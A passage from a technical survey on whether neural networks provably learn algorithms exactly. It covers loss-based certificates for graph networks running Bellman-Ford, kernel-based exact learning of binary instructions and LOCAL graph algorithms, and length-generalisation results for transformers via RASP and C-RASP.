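| Exact | 2, 2, 1, 0.5, −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly off | 2.004, 1.996, 1, 0.5, −0.5 | 1.002 | 0.998 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.032 |
| Shrinking | 0.9, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |

The slightly-off network passes with ε = 0.65, since 0.65/20 is just above 0.032. The theorem then guarantees its outputs only to within 65% of the correct value, plus or minus a further 0.65. Every candidate is actually within 0.2% of its correct value, and so is the output. The certificate is valid but very loose, and multiplying out the weights gives a much tighter bound.

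The shrinking network makes no errors on the four single-edge graphs, and only the two-edge paths reveal its error. In the four-node example from the beginning, node b is at distance 1 from the source, but the network's estimate for b is 1, then 0.9, then 0.81, because each round multiplies a settled distance by 0.9.

### Deep networks and a penalty on non-zero weights

The main theorem concerns networks with L layers of the kind that He, Jenne and colleagues trained. In each layer, f_agg computes the messages, and f_up updates a node from its old value and the minimum of its messages. Both are small networks with m layers each, and the whole network should perform K rounds of Bellman-Ford, with K no larger than L. A network like this has far more than five parameters and can fit a few small graphs in many ways, so a low error no longer determines the function. Nerem and colleagues therefore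 add a penalty:

loss = mean absolute error + η · (number of non-zero weights and biases).

The training set must contain certain path graphs and two other small graphs. Let M be the total number of nodes in the training set that are reachable from their sources. The lowest possible loss is then η(mL + mK + K). If

0 < ε < η < 1 / (2M(mL + mK + K))

and the network's loss is within ε of that minimum, its output at every node of every graph lies between (1 − Mε) and (1 + Mε) times the exact K-round distance. This is how the theorem states the result, but the proof in the appendix ends with 2Mε, which is the safer figure to use.

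For K = L = 2 and m = 1, the 18 required graphs have about 70 nodes in total. The count mL + mK + K is 6, so η must be below about 0.0012. Because ε is smaller than η, Mε is below 1/12, and the guaranteed relative error is below 1/6 even with the factor of 2. With m = 2, the count is 10, which is the number of parameters He, Jenne and colleagues expected to find in their two-layer network.

The proof takes four steps.

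1. Nerem and colleagues write down weights that perform K rounds exactly. In K of the layers, f_agg has two non-zero weights at its input, one for the neighbour's value and one for the edge length, and one in each later layer. Every f_up has one per layer. This makes K(m + 1) + mL in total, and any surplus layers simply copy their input.
2. They show that fewer weights cannot work. On a single edge of length 1 the correct answers are 0 and 1, but if any f_up is constant, both ends get the same output. The other test is a ladder of two parallel rows, with edges of length 0 along the rows and 1 between them. The ends of the rows are at distances 0 and 1 from the source, and a network can tell them apart only if K of its layers use both the neighbour's value and the edge length. Either failure adds at least 1/M to the mean error. The entire penalty at the minimum is less than 1/(2M), so leaving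 out a necessary weight never lowers the loss.
3. With exactly this many non-zero weights, all biases are zero and each node passes on a single number. The network reduces to K updates of the form h(v) ← μ_k · min over u of ( h(u) + ν_k·w(u,v) ).
4. The path graphs constrain these factors. One layer may double every value if a later layer halves it, so the individual factors can differ from 1. However, the product of all the μ's must be within 2Mε of 1, and so must each ν_k multiplied by the μ's from step k onwards. Induction over the K updates then extends the bound to every graph.

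Gradient descent cannot minimise this loss directly. Changing a weight from 0.5 to 0.4 leaves the number of non-zero weights the same, so the penalty provides no gradient for the optimiser to use. In the experiments, Nerem and colleagues instead penalised the sum of the weights' absolute values (an ℓ1 penalty) and used squared error.

They trained a two-layer network on two rounds of Bellman-Ford and tested it on 200 graphs, including cycles, random graphs and complete graphs with up to 200 nodes. The relative error was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it. On sparse random graphs with 1,000 nodes, the error was 0.0035 with the penalty and 0.0183 without it. When they ran each network three times in succession, to cover six rounds, the error was 0.0041 with the penalty and 0.0951 without it.

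A one-layer network gives the clearest evidence that low error on the small training graphs does not guarantee correctness. Its training error was 0.002 both with and without the penalty, but its test error was 0.00008 with the penalty and 0.212 without it.

Nerem and colleagues also report that the networks trained with the ℓ1 penalty met the theorem's condition on the loss. Even one surplus weight of 0.0001 would violate that condition, because it adds η to the loss and η is larger than ε. Gradient descent usually leaves surplus weights tiny but not exactly zero, so a verifier should set them to zero, measure the loss again and certify the resulting network.

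### Covering the whole input space

The proof for Bellman-Ford depends on the details of that algorithm. In *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, Wittig, Nerem and colleagues (2026) give a more general argument. It requires a measure of distance between inputs, each of which is a graph with a marked node.

It also needs two properties. For any radius r, a finite set of inputs must exist such that every possible input lies within r of one of them. This set is a cover, and it serves as the training set. Both the network f and the target f* must also change slowly, by at most B and B* times the distance between two inputs. For any input x and the nearest training input x_i,

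|f(x) − f*(x)| ≤ B·r + |f(x_i) − f*(x_i)| + B*·r.

The training error controls the middle term. To control B, Wittig and colleagues add the penalty η·max(0, B − B*), using an upper bound on B computed from the weights, such as the product of the sizes of the weight matrices. Then, for any ε below 1, it is enough to take r = ε/(6(1 + B*)) and reach a loss below both ε/(3N) and εη/(6(1 + B*)), where N is the number of training inputs. The design must also be able to approximate the target while keeping B at or below B*.

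Suppose the input is a single number between 0 and 1, with B* = 1, η = 1 and ε = 0.3. The radius is 0.025, so 20 evenly spaced points cover the interval, and the loss must be below 0.005. The limit is this low because the loss is an average over the points, and the whole error might be at one of them, where it could reach 20 × 0.005 = 0.1. With ten such numbers as input, covering the input space at the same radius takes 20^10 points, about 10 trillion.

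A finite cover of graphs of every size is possible because the output of a K-layer network at a node depends only on the graph within K hops, and a minimum ignores how many neighbours share a value. Wittig and colleagues use a distance under which two nodes are close if each neighbour of one resembles some neighbour of the other, and so on for K hops. A node with three neighbours can then be at distance zero from one with three thousand. Finite covers exist as long as the numbers on nodes and edges stay within a fixed range. The same holds for networks that take maximums or means.

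K rounds of Bellman-Ford meet these conditions, as do other problems that reduce to shortest paths, such as the knapsack problem, where the goal is to find the most valuable set of items whose total weight stays within a limit. For example, one item might have weight 2 and value 3, and another weight 3 and value 4, with a limit of 4. The graph has a node for each pair (items considered, weight so far). An edge that skips an item has length 0, and an edge that takes it has length minus its value. The shortest path skips the first item and takes the second, for a total length of −4, so the best value is 4. Each item needs one layer, so the guarantee covers any weight limit but only a bounded number of items.

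Wittig and colleagues also discuss PageRank, which scores each node using its neighbours' scores. In their version of the recurrence, however, every score starts at 1 and stays at 1, so the example is trivial.

Networks whose nodes add up their neighbours' messages do not meet the theorem's conditions if nodes can have any number of neighbours. Such a network can count neighbours, and different counts differ by at least 1. If the counts of two nodes differ by at most B times the distance between them, nodes with different counts are at least 1/B apart, so any finite set of nodes leaves some other node at least 1/B from all of its members. This does not prove that such networks cannot learn to count, because the theorem shows only that the conditions are sufficient, although the conference abstract calls them necessary.

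### What standard message passing cannot compute

For some tasks, no choice of weights produces the correct outputs, so no training loss could certify that the network is correct. Standard message passing gives two nodes the same output if their surroundings look the same at every step. In a ring of six nodes with edges of equal length and no marked source, all six outputs are identical, although the distances from any one node range from 0 to 3. Marking the source removes this obstacle, and Bellman-Ford already does so by starting the source at 0 and every other node at β. On random graphs with 64 nodes, Wittig and colleagues measured an error of 0.97 for networks without a marked source and 0.003 for networks with one.

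The total length of a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of edges that connects a graph, is harder. Take two graphs with six nodes each. In the first, edges of length 1 form a ring and edges of length 2 join opposite nodes. In the second, edges of length 1 form two triangles, and three edges of length 2 join each node of one triangle to a different node of the other. Every node in both graphs has two edges of length 1 and one of length 2, so a standard network gives the same output for both. But the minimum spanning tree of the first graph has five edges of length 1, for a total of 5, while that of the second has four edges of length 1 and one of length 2, for a total of 6. The network's output is therefore wrong by at least 0.5 on one of the graphs.

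Wittig and colleagues prove that even networks with one marked node cannot approximate this cost on all graphs. Networks that mark every node in turn and combine the results can approximate it, but they require more computation. The paper's framework covers spanning-tree algorithms only for these more powerful networks.

### A penalty with a gradient

For Bellman-Ford, Wittig and colleagues also replace the count of non-zero weights with a penalty that gradient descent can minimize. The penalty adds up the weights' absolute values, counting later layers more heavily because they rescale more of the edge lengths that have already entered the network. If several weights must multiply to 1, this penalty favours setting each to 1, because that gives the lowest sum of absolute values. For example, 2 and 0.5 add up to 2.5, while 1 and 1 add up to 2.

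The training set shrinks to K + 1 paths. Each contains a single length x, either as the source's starting value or on one of the K edges, and every other length is 0. The correct value at the last node is therefore always x. If ε is at most 1/2 and the loss is within ε of its minimum, then on every graph, the output for a node with true K-round distance y is within ε(y + 1) of y.

The constants are a serious obstacle. The theorem requires

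η ≥ 2K · exp(m(K² + 3K)) and x ≥ 4mKNη,

where N is again the number of training examples. For K = 2, m = 1 and the minimal training set, η must be at least 88,000 and x about 2.1 million. For K = 3, η is about 390 million and x about 19 billion. The lowest possible loss is then around 7 billion, and a verifier has to establish that the network's loss is within one half of it. Ordinary 32-bit numbers of that size are 512 apart, so the check itself would need higher precision.

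Wittig and colleagues describe two ways to avoid the exponential requirement on η. One is to remove all biases from the network. The other is to include the training paths twice, with lengths x and 2x, so that comparing the two outputs exposes any bias. With no biases and η = 0.1, x = 2.4 is enough for K = 2.

The experiments comparing penalties did use η = 0.1. On test graphs with 64 to 1,024 nodes, the error stayed at about 0.003 with the paper's penalty and between 0.005 and 0.006 with a plain ℓ1 penalty. A penalty on squared weights gave errors between 0.013 and 0.037 that varied widely between runs. The small, steady errors with the paper's penalty are encouraging, but η was far below what the version of the theorem that allows biases requires.

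Their proof also assumes that each minimum compares single numbers. If nodes send several numbers, the network takes the minimum in each position separately and may combine one neighbour's first number with another's second. The result can be lower than the length of any real path. Nerem and colleagues avoid this problem because their penalty leaves only one number per node. Wittig and colleagues conjecture that adding one training graph would solve the problem.

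### Using the certificate

For Bellman-Ford, the check takes little computation. A verifier runs the trained network on a few small graphs and compares the total loss, including the penalty, with a known minimum. The general theorem is much harder to use because it guarantees that a suitable training set exists without constructing it, and Wittig and colleagues warn that finding one may take a lot of computation.

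Much of the guarantee comes from the network's algorithmic alignment, and the network needs at least as many layers as the algorithm has rounds. A network that uses attention or takes means could score just as well on the same small graphs without gaining any guarantee. With the penalty of Nerem and colleagues, a certified network with K = L = 2 and m = 1 has only six non-zero weights. A verifier could then also multiply these weights out to get a tighter bound, as with the five-parameter network.

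The guarantee is also approximate, which matters when a network runs repeatedly. A relative error of 0.2% per pass can grow to 22% after 100 passes. In exact Bellman-Ford, extra rounds don't change settled distances, but a network that multiplies them by 0.998 on each pass leaves a neighbour of the source with only 13.5% of its true distance after 1,000 passes. If all edge lengths are whole numbers and the estimates stay below 250, an error of 0.2% is less than one half. Rounding every estimate after each pass, and resetting unreached nodes to β, removes the error before it can grow and makes the guarantee exact.

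Neither paper proves that gradient descent will reach the required loss, so repeated training may never produce a network that passes. Ruling this out requires a theorem about the training process.

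## Exact learning from instructions, and whether it is programming

Theorems about the training process exist for extremely wide networks because their training can be solved exactly. As the number of neurons in a network with one hidden layer grows without limit, each weight has to move only slightly for the outputs to fit the training data. For such small movements, the output is almost a linear function of the weights, so gradient descent on squared error behaves like an ordinary regression.

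The neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′) measures how strongly a training step on input x′ changes the output at input x. In a very wide network it stays fixed throughout training. If X stands for the training inputs and Y for their correct outputs, the trained network's output at a new input x has the mean

μ(x) = Θ(x, X) · Θ(X, X)⁻¹ · Y.

This is a weighted sum of the training outputs. The outputs of individual networks vary around it because the networks start from different random weights. In *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*, Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025) use the formula to prove that training produces networks that execute binary algorithms exactly, with a probability as close to 1 as the designer wants.

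### Instructions as training samples

They divide the bits of the algorithm's state into small blocks and write the transition rule as instructions. Each instruction names a pattern in one block and the bits to set to 1 when that pattern occurs. All other bits become 0. Adding two binary numbers p and q takes four instructions per position i:

| Block | Pattern | Bit to set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| p and q at i | 0, 1 | p at i |
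| p and q at i | 1, 0 | p at i |
| p and q at i | 1, 1 | carry at i |
| carry at i | 1 | q at i + 1 (at the last position, the carry itself) |

Repeating these instructions adds the bits, moves the carries into q, and adds again. For ℓ-bit numbers, the result is complete after at most 2ℓ steps.

Each instruction becomes one training sample, and sample j has a 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. During a run, the encoder puts a 1 in the position of every instruction whose pattern is present. It then divides the vector by √n, where n is the number of matching instructions, so that the vector has length 1. Training for inputs of two 10-bit numbers takes 40 samples, although there are more than a million such pairs.

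This encoding makes all samples orthogonal, which simplifies the formula for μ(x). The outputs of matching instructions receive a positive weight w₁, and those of all the others a weight w₀ that is zero or slightly negative. For 2 + 3 (p = 10 and q = 11 in binary), two of the eight samples match: "0, 1" at the lowest position and "1, 1" at the next. The weights are then w₁ = 0.564 and w₀ = −0.011.

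| Output bit | Matching instructions that set it | Other instructions that set it | Mean output | Bit after threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, lowest | 1 | 1 | 0.553 | 1 |
| p, second | 0 | 2 | −0.023 | 0 |
| First carry | 0 | 1 | −0.011 | 0 |
| Last carry | 1 | 1 | 0.553 | 1 |
| q, second | 0 | 1 | −0.011 | 0 |

A threshold at zero restores exact bits, so small errors cannot accumulate across steps. The last carry followed by p gives binary 101, which is 5.

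A bit that should be 1 comes out wrong if too many non-matching instructions also set it. The proof therefore requires fewer than −w₁/w₀ of them. When many instructions match, this ratio is roughly k/n − 1, where k is the number of samples. For addition, the ratio always exceeds 1 and at most one non-matching instruction sets each bit, so the requirement is met. For multiplication, Back de Luca and colleagues raise the ratio by padding the training set with samples that never match. They do the same for "subtract and branch if negative", a single machine instruction that can express any program given enough memory.

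The remaining difficulty is the scatter between networks. In the example, one network's output has a standard deviation of about 0.09, eight times the distance between −0.011 and the threshold. The remedy is to train N networks from different random weights and average their outputs. With standard deviation σ and a permitted failure probability δ, it is enough that

N ≥ 8 · max(σ²/μ²) · ln(2k/δ).

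For the five bits in the table and δ = 1%, this gives about 3,800 networks. Nearly all of them are needed because the means of the bits that should be 0 lie so close to the threshold.

The proof does not account for bits that no instruction sets, such as the lowest bit of q. Their mean is exactly zero, so averaging cannot determine their sign. A designer can fix these bits at 0 or add a sample that sets them but never matches.

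To cover every input and every step at once, the ensemble must grow in proportion to ℓ² for both addition and multiplication. With probability 1 − δ over the random starting weights, training yields one ensemble that is correct on all inputs of the given size.

### The same method on a graph

Longer numbers need a larger input vector, so the network has to be trained again. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* reduces this problem by running the same ensemble at every node of a graph. One application of the network computes

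F(X) = N(X)·P_C + A·N(X)·P_M.

N(X) contains every node's bits after averaging and thresholding. P_C selects the bits that a node keeps, and P_M selects the bits it sends. Multiplying by A gives each node the sum of its own message and its neighbours' messages.

Adding messages could garble them, so each node writes only into a slot with its own number. Two neighbours of the same node are at most two hops apart, so a number only has to be unique within two hops. If no node has more than D neighbours, D² + 1 numbers are enough.

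The paper illustrates this with two connected nodes that each hold one bit and must compute the logical AND of the two bits. A node's number and bit can form one block, and its two message slots can form another. The instructions preserve the number and bit, copy a bit of 1 into the node's own slot, and set the result to 1 when both slots contain 1. If both bits are 1, the run goes as follows.

| Stage | Left node: bit, slots, result | Right node: bit, slots, result |
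|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 00, 0 | 1, 00, 0 |
| Both apply the instructions | 1, 10, 0 | 1, 01, 0 |
| Both exchange messages | 1, 11, 0 | 1, 11, 0 |
| Both apply the instructions again | 1, 10, 1 | 1, 01, 1 |

If the right node's bit were 0, both nodes would have 10 in their slots after the exchange. No instruction matches that pattern, so the result would stay 0. The training data contains no graphs, because the message exchange is hard-wired and training covers only the instructions.

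### The theorem for the LOCAL model

LOCAL is a standard model of distributed computing. In each round, every node sends a message to its neighbours and computes a new state from its old state and the messages it receives.

The theorem covers every LOCAL algorithm whose states, messages and working memory have a fixed maximum size, on graphs in which no node has more than D neighbours. For each such algorithm, there is a training set from which the network learns to execute it exactly, with arbitrarily high probability. The training set grows linearly with the sizes of the state and messages, and quadratically with D. The ensemble grows polynomially with D and logarithmically with the numbers of rounds and nodes.

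The proof gives each node a small Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The node's own bits hold the tape, with one block per cell. If the machine needs τ steps for its local computation, one LOCAL round takes τ + 4 applications of the network. The extra four load the state and messages onto the tape and copy the results out again. The full bound on the number of training samples is of order

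r · ((s + D²g + m)·a + m·r),

where s, g and m are the numbers of tape cells for the state, for one message and for the whole tape, a is the number of bits per symbol, and r is the number of entries in the machine's rule table. A complicated local computation can therefore require a very large training set even if its states and messages are small.

For four algorithms, the paper gives the instructions directly, without going through a Turing machine. Message flooding, the simplest, passes a message from neighbour to neighbour until every node has it. In the table, n is the number of nodes, d is the largest hop distance between two nodes, and l is the number of bits used to store each number. The sizes leave out constant factors.

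| Algorithm | Training samples | Applications of the network | Maximum number of nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message flooding | l·D² | D²·d | none |
| Breadth-first search | l·D³ | n·(l·D + l·d + D²·d) | 2^l − 1 |
| Depth-first search | l·D³ | n·D·(l + D²) | 2^l − 1 |
| Bellman-Ford | l·D² | n²·(l·D + l·d + D²·d) | 2^l − 1 |

Working bit by bit is slow. For n = 100, l = 7, D = 3 and d = 10, the formula for Bellman-Ford gives 1.8 million applications, while the ordinary round-by-round version needs at most 99 rounds.

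### Assumptions and experiments

Both theorems describe the limit of infinite width and give no error bound for a network of finite width. Back de Luca and colleagues trained networks with 50,000 hidden neurons, but only to permute up to 30 bits, because addition and multiplication would have required too many networks. They instead calculated μ(x) directly for addition and multiplication and confirmed that it gave correct results for numbers of up to 10 bits.

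The experiments in *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* have the same limitation. They tested trained networks only on message flooding. As the ensemble grew, accuracy across all seven-node trees rose to 100%, with far fewer networks than the theoretical bound requires. For each of the four algorithms, calculating μ(x) directly gave the right answer on 100 random graphs with two to seven nodes and at most three neighbours per node. This confirms that the instructions are correct but does not test whether finite networks learn them.

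Another experiment examined collisions, which occur when several instructions set the same bit. In a star graph, one leaf had to send a 1 to the centre. Each message slot had its own instruction, all of them setting the same result bit, and every instruction that didn't match added a negative amount to that bit. With nine or more nodes, the total was no longer positive and the message was lost. A chain of auxiliary bits solved this. Each instruction sets its own bit, each bit sets the next one, and the last sets the result. The number of collisions then stays constant, but the run takes more steps. The designer therefore has to arrange the instructions to suit the kernel, as well as make them correct.

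### How much of the algorithm the designer supplies

An obvious objection is that a training set that lists every instruction is already a program. The training set for addition is a truth table repeated at each position, and the network learns nothing about position 4 from the samples for position 3. A few lines of ordinary code could execute this table without thousands of networks or any probability of failure.

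The objection is correct about the method's practical value, because the designer has already written the whole transition rule. The network still generalises in one respect, since each training sample shows a single instruction and a run requires it to apply many at once. The theorem is valuable for what it establishes about gradient descent. A certificate based on low loss applies only if training reaches that loss, whereas this proof covers training as well. Back de Luca and colleagues list explicit access to the instructions as a limitation, and leave open whether a network could infer the instructions from partial traces.

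Whether a network has learned "without explicit programming" is thus a matter of degree. At one extreme, a compiler sets every weight. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2023, produces transformer weights from programs written in RASP, a small language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. ALTA, a 2024 successor by Shaw and colleagues, adds loops. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* proves a more general result for algorithms that consist of a fixed circuit of elementary operations, such as addition and maximum. Replacing each operation with a small block of neurons turns a circuit with error ε into a network with error at most 2ε. For shortest paths between all pairs of nodes in a graph of fixed size, the number of non-zero weights grows only with log(1/ε). Such a network can be made as accurate as desired, but it is not necessarily exact.

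Hints give a network less information than a list of instructions, because they show the algorithm's states only on sample inputs. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) provides even less. Its network controls a device that reads one symbol at a time from an unlimited grid, writes a symbol and moves. The training traces contain what the device reads and does, but not the internal state that determines its next action.

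After training on 25 traces of binary addition with numbers of at most three digits, such networks added 5,000-digit numbers correctly in every test. A sum of that length takes about 50 million consecutive correct actions. Another network, with 4,335 parameters, learned from 75 traces to run programs written on the grid, including five that were not used in training. Papazov and colleagues proved that discrete controllers extracted from their networks are correct. For the networks themselves, the proof needs further assumptions, which they support only with experiments.

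The traces alone don't determine the algorithm. Papazov and colleagues constructed a faulty 14-state controller that reproduces every trace for numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. The correct controller has 11 states. Training usually didn't produce the faulty version, even in networks large enough to represent it, and nobody has explained why.

Input-output pairs give a learner the least information about the algorithm. E. M. Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can identify every computable function from such pairs, however many it receives. His result still allows a suitably designed learner to learn one particular function, as Mohsenvand's networks did with depth-first search.

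| What the designer supplies | Example | What training has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight | Tracr | Nothing |
| Every instruction | Back de Luca and colleagues | How to apply several instructions at once |
| All states on sample inputs | Rodionov and Prokhorenkova | The transition rule |
| Observations and actions on sample inputs | Papazov and colleagues | The states and the transition rule |
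| Inputs and outputs | Mohsenvand | The whole procedure |

In all of these examples, somebody already had the algorithm. Papazov and colleagues designed their expert controllers by hand to produce the traces, and researchers normally run the algorithm to get input-output pairs too. The scale measures how much of the algorithm the network is given, and a low position on it doesn't show that the network could solve a problem for which no algorithm exists.

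### Whether to learn the algorithm at all

*Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) argues that general-purpose AI needs exact learning. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over a distribution of inputs, while exact learning minimises the largest loss on any single input. Developers of a general-purpose system do not know which inputs users will choose, so the system has to perform well on every distribution. This is equivalent to performing well on every input, because a distribution can put all its weight on a single input.

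They want a learned system instead of a formal one because someone has to state every fact for a formal system. A person told that "all buildings have windows" concludes that a particular house has windows, but a formal system must also be told that a house is a building. Much of their evidence is mistakes made by language models such as GPT-4, which newer models have far surpassed. The argument about unknown inputs does not depend on those mistakes, but it doesn't show that the network must execute the algorithm itself, because a learned system could interpret the question and pass the calculation to ordinary code.

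*Probing the foundations of neural algorithmic reasoning* (Ong, 2023) argues for using the original algorithm. A developer can place a differentiable version of it between a learned module that produces its inputs and another that uses its outputs. The algorithm needs no training and keeps its guarantee. Veličković and Blundell object that relying on single numbers, as in their railway example, creates a bottleneck that a trained processor would avoid.

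Ong tested that claim on a synthetic shortest-path task and found that trained processors did not overcome the bottleneck. The problem seemed to be that the network could run only one copy of the algorithm at a time. Running many copies in parallel removed the disadvantage while preserving correctness. This evidence comes from one benchmark, and some algorithms have only approximate differentiable versions. The guarantee also doesn't cover the numbers that the learned module supplies to the algorithm. If that module outputs 3 for a road of length 4, the algorithm finds the exact shortest route for the wrong lengths. A trained processor with a proof of exact execution would have the same weakness.

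## How long the training examples must be

For Bellman-Ford, eight small graphs were enough to determine a network's behaviour on every graph, because the network's design allowed so few functions. A transformer's design allows far more. Suppose a researcher trains a transformer to accept strings that contain more a's than b's, using every string of up to 50 symbols. The rules "more a's than b's" and "more a's than b's, but at most 50 more" both fit these examples, because they first disagree on a string of 51 a's. A learner that always prefers the simpler rule gets this task right, but if the second rule were the target, the same learner would be wrong until it saw strings of 51 symbols.

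Suppose a learner lists all candidate rules from simple to complex and always returns the first one that fits every example so far. Gold proved in 1967 that such a learner eventually settles on the target rule, which is called identification in the limit. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) restates this result for strings of increasing length: from some length on, the learner returns the target every time. This happens because only finitely many wrong rules are ahead of the target on the list, and each disagrees with the target on some string, so the examples eventually eliminate them all. The list has to consist of programs that always halt. No computer can produce such a list for all computable functions, so this result doesn't conflict with Gold's theorem that no learner can identify all of them.

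The learner can never tell whether it has converged, because the examples at the next length might include a counterexample. If it had to be certain before giving an answer, it could learn a target only if the examples at some length ruled out every other candidate. This condition fails even when the candidates are the finite sets of strings, because the target might contain one more string longer than all the examples.

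### Programs that count

Researchers use RASP, a programming language that Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021, to describe which rules are simple for a transformer. A RASP program applies a fixed list of operations, without loops or branches, to turn one sequence into another of the same length. Some operations change the value at each position separately. Others imitate attention by computing, for each position, the average of the values at the positions that pass a test.

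C-RASP, which Yang and Chiang introduced in 2024, works with counts instead of averages. This program tests whether a string has more a's than b's:

A(i) = number of a's in positions 1 to i

B(i) = number of b's in positions 1 to i

M(i) = 1 if A(i) > B(i), otherwise 0

The value of M at the last position is the answer. On the string abbaa, the program runs as follows.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
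|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | a | b | b | a | a |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| M | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A transformer can compare the counts A(i) and B(i) with an attention head that gives equal weight to every position up to i. The head computes A(i)/i and B(i)/i, and the larger fraction corresponds to the larger count. The same weights work at every length if the arithmetic is precise enough.

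A program can also count the positions that passed an earlier test. For example, to check that brackets balance and never nest more than four deep, a program can count the positions where the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing brackets so far is below 0 or above 4. It accepts if this count is 0 and the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Because the count of positions depends on the counts of brackets, the program has depth 2 and needs two layers.

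### The conjecture and its tests

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if a short program in RASP-L, a restricted form of RASP, solves the task at every length and the training data is varied enough that no shorter program fits it. RASP-L allows only small integers, and its programs can compare positions or step to the next one but cannot do other arithmetic on them.

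Researchers tested transformers on seven tasks. Four have short RASP-L programs: counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying a string without repeated symbols. Transformers trained on these tasks generalised well to longer inputs. For example, a network trained on counts of at most 50 numbers was almost always right on counts of 100. The researchers found no short program for addition, parity (whether the number of 1s is odd) or copying strings with repeated symbols. On addition and parity, accuracy was no better than chance on inputs only five symbols longer than those in training.

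More convincingly, changing a task so that it had a shorter program also improved generalisation. For addition, Zhou and colleagues marked matching digits with the same letter and had the network write the answer from the lowest digit up, so that each carry depended only on what the network had just written. Most networks trained on more than 40 digits then added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even with the longest possible chains of carries. Parity became learnable when the network wrote down a running result after each 1. On the task of finding the most frequent symbol, accuracy fell when the network had to write out intermediate work in a format that no short program could produce.

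*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang et al., 2024) proves a version of the conjecture. For each length n, an ideal learner picks a transformer that matches the target on all inputs up to length n/2 and nearly minimises a penalty. The penalty grows with the number of layers and heads, the precision, the size of the weights and the attention between distant positions. If a C-RASP program computes the target, there is a length N₀ such that, for every n above N₀, any transformer the learner picks is correct on all inputs up to length n. The program may use a position's place in a repeating cycle and look back a fixed distance.

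The proof resembles Gold's argument. The penalty leaves the learner only finitely many algorithms to choose from, and each one either fails at some length or is correct at every length. The theorem does not give N₀, so nobody can use it to decide when to stop training.

Huang and colleagues also proved that their result does not apply to some tasks. In the transformers it covers, the number of bits that can pass from the first half of an input to the second grows at most logarithmically with the input's length. Copying an arbitrary binary string requires one bit per symbol, so no such transformer can copy strings of every length. For the same reason, none can add numbers of every length.

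Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on lengths 101 to 150, counting a test string as correct only if every output was correct. The results on eight algorithmic tasks matched the predictions. On 17 simple languages, transformers generalised on the 13 for which the team had found a C-RASP program and failed on the four for which it had proved that none exists. One of the four requires only remembering the last symbol that was not a blank. Transformers can in principle express such tasks, as *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) points out, so knowing what they can express would not have predicted the failures. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes C-RASP as the standard formalism for transformers of this type.

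A network that generalises to longer examples may still not follow the algorithm's steps. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) studies looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly, on tasks such as repeatedly applying a polynomial modulo a fixed number. The transformers succeeded more often on tasks in which later steps merge different states. For example, squaring modulo 8 turns 1, 3, 5 and 7 all into 1, so a network that stores only "odd" can still give the right answer.

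### A length that guarantees generalisation

Chen and colleagues look for a length that a verifier can calculate in advance. They measure the complexity of each rule, for example by the length of its shortest program, and define N(c) as the smallest length such that any two different rules of complexity at most c disagree on some string no longer than N(c). If the target has complexity at most c and the examples include every string up to length N(c), the simplest rule that fits them is correct at every length, because any incorrect rule of complexity at most c would contradict at least one example. With shorter examples, two different rules may fit equally well, and any learner will then choose incorrectly when one of them is the target.

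A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and has a fixed number of states. For automata with c states, N(c) is at most 2c − 2. Parity needs two states, so strings of at most two bits are enough. The smallest automaton that fits all seven such strings, including the empty one, computes parity at every length. Transformers nevertheless fail to generalise on parity, even though the rule is simple for an automaton.

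One-layer C-RASP programs, as Chen and colleagues define them, accept a string of length n if

p·A − q·n − r > 0,

where A is the number of a's and p, q and r are integers. T is an upper limit on their absolute values. The majority rule has p = 2, q = 1 and r = 0, so T is 2. For these programs, N is at most of order T².

The square comes from a short calculation. Each program compares A with a threshold, (q·n + r)/p, that is linear in n. Two thresholds with different slopes cross at a length of at most 2T². After that they move apart by at least 1/T² per symbol, so within another T² symbols there is a whole number between them. If that number is a possible count of a's, the two programs disagree on a string of that length with that many a's. For T = 10, such a number appears by length 300.

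The two-layer result covers a restricted family of programs. The first layer has K tests, each of which checks at every position whether the share of a's so far exceeds a certain fraction. The second layer counts how often each test was passed and compares a weighted sum of the counts, with integer weights, to a multiple of n. T again limits the integers, including those in the fractions. One such program, with K = 1 and T = 2, accepts a string if a's are in the majority so far at more than half of its positions. Chen and colleagues prove that N is at most T raised to a power of order K. With T = 10 and K = 5, T^K is 100,000, and the exponent in the theorem can be larger than K. The family has no constant offsets, so it excludes the bracket program, which compares A − B with 4.

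### Where no computable bound exists

Chen and colleagues also show that N(c) has a computable upper bound exactly when an algorithm can decide whether two programs compute the same function. Given a bound, an algorithm can decide this by comparing the programs on every string up to that length. Conversely, an algorithm that can decide equality can go through the finitely many programs of complexity at most c, find every pair that compute different functions, and search for the shortest string that separates each pair. The longest of these strings gives N(c).

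Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, used this connection to prove that no computable bound exists for general C-RASP programs, even with two layers. Their starting point is Hilbert's tenth problem. No algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. For any such equation, they construct a C-RASP program that accepts some string exactly when a solution exists:

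1. They break the equation into small ones of the forms x = c, x + y = z and x·y = z.
2. They represent each variable's value by the number of times its letter occurs in the string. The equation x + y = z then becomes a comparison of counts.
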